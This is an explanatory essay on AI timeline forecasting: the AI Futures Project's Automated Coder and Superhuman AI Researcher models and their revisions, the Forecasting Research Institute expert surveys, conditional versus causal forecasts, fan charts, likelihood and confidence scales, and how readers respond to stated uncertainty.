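In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published a weighted mixture for the AI Futures Project. They forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, which is AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would sooner lose all its human programmers than give up using AI to write code. One of their methods extrapolates time horizons and another extrapolates AI company revenue. The third, their favourite, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. In its simplest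 form it assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time to Automated Coder = d × log₂[(u_AC − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

Here u is today's uplift, u_AC is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, and d is the doubling time of u − 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, u_AC = 20 and d = five months, which put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028. He treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for today's uplift, and using that value moves the date to spring 2030.

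The published forecasts also include each author's own adjustments.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters' 10% dates are five months apart, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. They mostly disagree about how long it could take to develop an Automated Coder if progress slows, and recent data can't settle that disagreement.

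Their adjustments also went in different directions. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo's reason is the weakest, since he chose the inputs for all three methods himself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when choosing inputs, although they tried not to look at the results first.

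Within three months, the forecasters could check their August model against new evidence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's assessment of Anthropic implies AI has sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

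Such a surprise should shift weight towards other models. Suppose a forecaster had put 80% on a model that gave the speed-up a 4% chance and 20% on an alternative that gave it 40%. Once the speed-up is certain, the alternative's probability rises to

(0.20 × 0.40) ÷ (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.04) ≈ 71%

METR's estimate is uncertain, so the actual shift should be smaller.

One of the new forecasts keeps the old model but uses only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate. Its median for the next milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is February 2027. But those histories are a small and unusual subset of the simulations from a model that had just predicted poorly. Lifland and colleagues also report simpler extrapolations, which range from July 2027 to mid-2028. They have not yet reached firm conclusions about why the model was wrong.

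### Reading a revised forecast

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts for several milestones. These forecasts are its two main authors' median estimates. It defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

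| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
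| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved by about a year, even though he gave November 2027 in one forecast and 2027 in a later one. Those two dates are for different milestones.

Newspapers made a similar mistake in January 2026. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that several articles compared the most likely year from the old forecast with a new median, or with the date the model gives when every input is at its median. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. A forecaster who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and the rest to later years has 2027 as the most likely year and 2030 as the median. The title of the *AI 2027* scenario encouraged the confusion. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and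 colleagues (2025) added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

The forecasts also depend on conditions. The title of the November update says the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027, but the forecast itself is that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive that year if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Suppose the chance of arrival in 2027 is 60% without such a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 47.5%, so an arrival that is likely without a slowdown is slightly less likely than not overall.

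The same update gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This range more likely covers the different probabilities of several authors than the uncertainty around a single probability.

Until August 2026, it wasn't clear whether the project's forecasts allowed for slowdowns unrelated to technical limits. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates did, while some authors assumed there would be no such slowdowns. Since then, the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government had slowed development before the change, nobody could have scored the earlier forecasts fairly.

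Revisions aren't in themselves evidence of bad forecasting. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives ordinary reasons for moving its dates earlier, including METR's new tasks and the results of new models. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should revise now. It also recommends following individual forecasters, since a change in who answers can by itself move an average.

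Large revisions can also show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated. If a calibrated forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, the chance that this estimate ever rises to 60% is at most one in six, because the event must happen in at least 60% of the cases where the estimate reaches 60%, but in only 10% of cases overall. A forecaster whose 10% estimates often climb to 60% is starting too low. Date ranges can also widen as evidence arrives. The AI Futures Project expects its ranges to narrow on average, but says they could widen if progress slows, because the remaining probability would then spread over more years.

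### What experts mean by 2050

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050. That date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. An expert who gave both answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, not 50%.

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
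| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058. This is approximate, because the multiplication combines medians from separate answers.

The definition is also demanding. The system has to be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast is for when most of the panel will agree that this has happened. The AI Futures Project's AGI dates use a different definition and different conditions, so the gap between the two forecasts doesn't only reflect disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

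A single median also hides how much the experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that individual experts' uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts. If the two variances are equal, the panel's standard deviation is √2 times a typical expert's, or about 40% larger, so a planner who relies on one typical expert's range will underestimate the panel's uncertainty.

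### Conditional forecasts aren't estimates of cause

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how forecasts change under different policies or levels of investment, because decision-makers can't tell from a probability alone whether their actions would matter. Conditional forecasts are also useful when a predictor is unstable, since a forecaster who doesn't know whether compute will keep growing can give one forecast for each case.

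Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns against treating a conditional question as a causal one. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast or a slow path, and governments are more likely to slow it down on the fast path.

| | Chance of a slowdown | Milestone by 2030 without one | Milestone by 2030 with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Slow path | 10% | 20% | 10% |

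The slowdown delays the milestone on both paths. Yet the chance of reaching it by 2030 is 44% if there is a slowdown and 38% if there isn't, because a slowdown is a sign that AI is on the fast path. A correct conditional forecast would therefore make the policy look counterproductive. To estimate the policy's effect, the forecaster has to compare the same mix of paths with and without a slowdown, which gives a 30% chance with it and 50% without it.

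### Scenarios and fan charts

The International AI Safety Report is a review for governments by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its February 2026 edition says that, by 2030, AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This means only that the evidence doesn't rule out any of these outcomes, not that they are equally likely or that experts know nothing.

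This set of scenarios is a defensible summary of the evidence about breaks, but it is compatible with almost any outcome, so its accuracy can't be scored. Adding probabilities would make scoring possible. The mixture at the start of this section does this, giving much the same scenarios weights of 15%, 70% and 15%.

Scenario questions can also be hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, objected that respondents could not choose "none of the three". The institute also had to correct a result after publishing *Introducing LEAP*. The 23% for rapid progress was the share of panellists that respondents expected to pick that scenario, not a probability. With an expected share of 23%, the chance that a majority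 will pick the scenario could be anywhere from 0% to 46%.

The Bank of England has much more experience with ranges, having begun publishing fan charts of its inflation forecasts in 1996. The charts' shaded bands widen with lead time. If the same economic circumstances occurred 100 times, the Bank would expect inflation to fall inside the fan 90 times. It bases the fan's width mainly on its past forecast errors, and its policymakers adjust that width using their judgement.

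Past forecast errors are a poor guide to future ones after a structural break. In November 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 5% in April 2022. It was 9% that April and 11.1% in October. In a 2024 review, Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank drop its fan charts because he thought they had weak conceptual foundations and conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly. He advised publishing alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast to show what could go wrong and how the Bank might respond.

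This is good advice for an institution that has to explain decisions, but scenarios without probabilities can't be tested for calibration. AI forecasters would also struggle to draw a fan chart, because they have almost no record of past errors on forecasts made more than a year ahead.

### Separating likelihood from confidence

Two forecasters can give the same probability for different reasons. Suppose one model gives a milestone a 90% chance, another gives it 15%, and a forecaster gives the first model 60% of the weight and the second 40%. The combined probability is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15, or 60%. A second forecaster may get 60% from both models. Once it becomes clear which model is right, the first forecaster's probability could move to 90% or 15%, while the second's would stay at 60%.

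The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. IPCC guidance mostly reserves likelihoods for high-confidence findings.

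On these scales, a forecaster might call continued growth in time horizons over the next three years "likely, with low confidence". "Low confidence" here means that a break in one predictor could change the "likely" rating. It doesn't specify how wide the range should be, so it works better alongside an interval than in place of one. Confidence ratings are also easy to misuse. In a 2010 review, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, criticised IPCC authors for attaching high confidence to statements too vague to be proved wrong.

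Readers also don't follow the scales closely. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Putting the numbers next to the words brought the answers closer to the intended meanings.

### How readers respond to uncertainty

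Forecasters may leave out ranges because they fear that people will trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They showed people facts such as unemployment figures, with the uncertainty stated as a numerical range or in words. People noticed the uncertainty in both forms. Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly, while vague wording, such as saying that a figure could be somewhat higher or lower, reduced it more.

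Those figures described the present, whereas Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had people use forecasts of overnight temperature to decide whether to salt roads. Those who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only a temperature. Stating uncertainty matters more for AI forecasts because people often have to revise them. In *When evidence changes*, Dries and colleagues (2024) had people read an announcement about a new vaccine and later told them that the evidence had changed. Trust fell less if the announcement had mentioned uncertainty.

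Disagreement seems harder to communicate. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed earlier experiments and found that quantified error ranges usually had neutral or positive effects, while disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. The forecasters' three very different 90% dates for an Automated Coder may therefore reduce trust more than one equally wide range would, although they are more informative. None of these experiments used a forecast with a 40-year range, so the results may not fully apply here.

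### Whether to give dates

The best reason to give dates is that people can check them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that Anthropic's prediction is unlikely to come true but gives the company some credit for making it. It also says the prediction would be better if it were more precise and came with intermediate predictions to show whether it was on track. Kokotajlo and colleagues made *AI 2027* concrete because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. On AXRP, Lifland says working through a specific hypothesis in detail can be useful even if it is unlikely.

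The main objection is that readers place more confidence in a date than its author does. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are starting to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He argues that a plan should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. Public attention to dates can also fluctuate much more than the technology does. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes noisy changes in sentiment during years when AI steadily became more useful.

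Sarma and colleagues want planners to use forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for rather than to optimise around a single date. They also suggest triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

These objections apply far more to a single date than to probabilities for several dates. Lifland's August forecast of 10% by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030 gives planners a reason to prepare for both dates, and people can score it later. Forecasters who give no dates avoid embarrassment, but planners still have to decide by some date and will probably supply their own forecasts.

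### A forecast that others can check

A forecast should include enough detail for someone else to judge when to stop relying on it. The one-year example from the start of this section could read as follows.

- The target is the longest 50% time horizon that METR reports one year from now, for any publicly released model, on its current tasks and with cheating counted as failure.
- The median is 64 hours, with a 90% range from 26 to 157 hours.
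- The predictor is calendar time, and the data window is the past six years.
- The range includes a 30% chance that growth has changed by one doubling a year, with a slowdown and a speed-up equally likely.
- Backtests of this method reach about one year ahead.
- The forecast is void if METR changes its tasks without publishing a way to convert the results.
- The forecaster will revise it if the longest time horizon after six months is below 21 hours or above 49.

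Of the last two conditions, a change in the tasks makes the forecast impossible to score, while unexpectedly fast or slow growth only makes it out of date. When growth surprises forecasters, they should keep the original forecast on record next to the revised one, because if they could cancel it, they would never have a miss on their record.

If the old trend holds, the six-month result has a 90% chance of falling between 21 and 49 hours. After a break of the assumed size, it would fall outside that range about 39% of the time. A result outside it therefore raises the probability of a break from 30% to

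(0.30 × 0.39) ÷ (0.30 × 0.39 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 63%

A result inside it lowers the probability to about 23%.

These figures leave out measurement error. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, was much wider than the band of 21 to 49 hours, so measurement error in a single model's result would often trigger a revision. Requiring two models from different companies to fall outside the band would make these mistaken revisions rarer, but it would also delay warranted ones. Both results could still be wrong in the same direction if METR's tasks were flawed.
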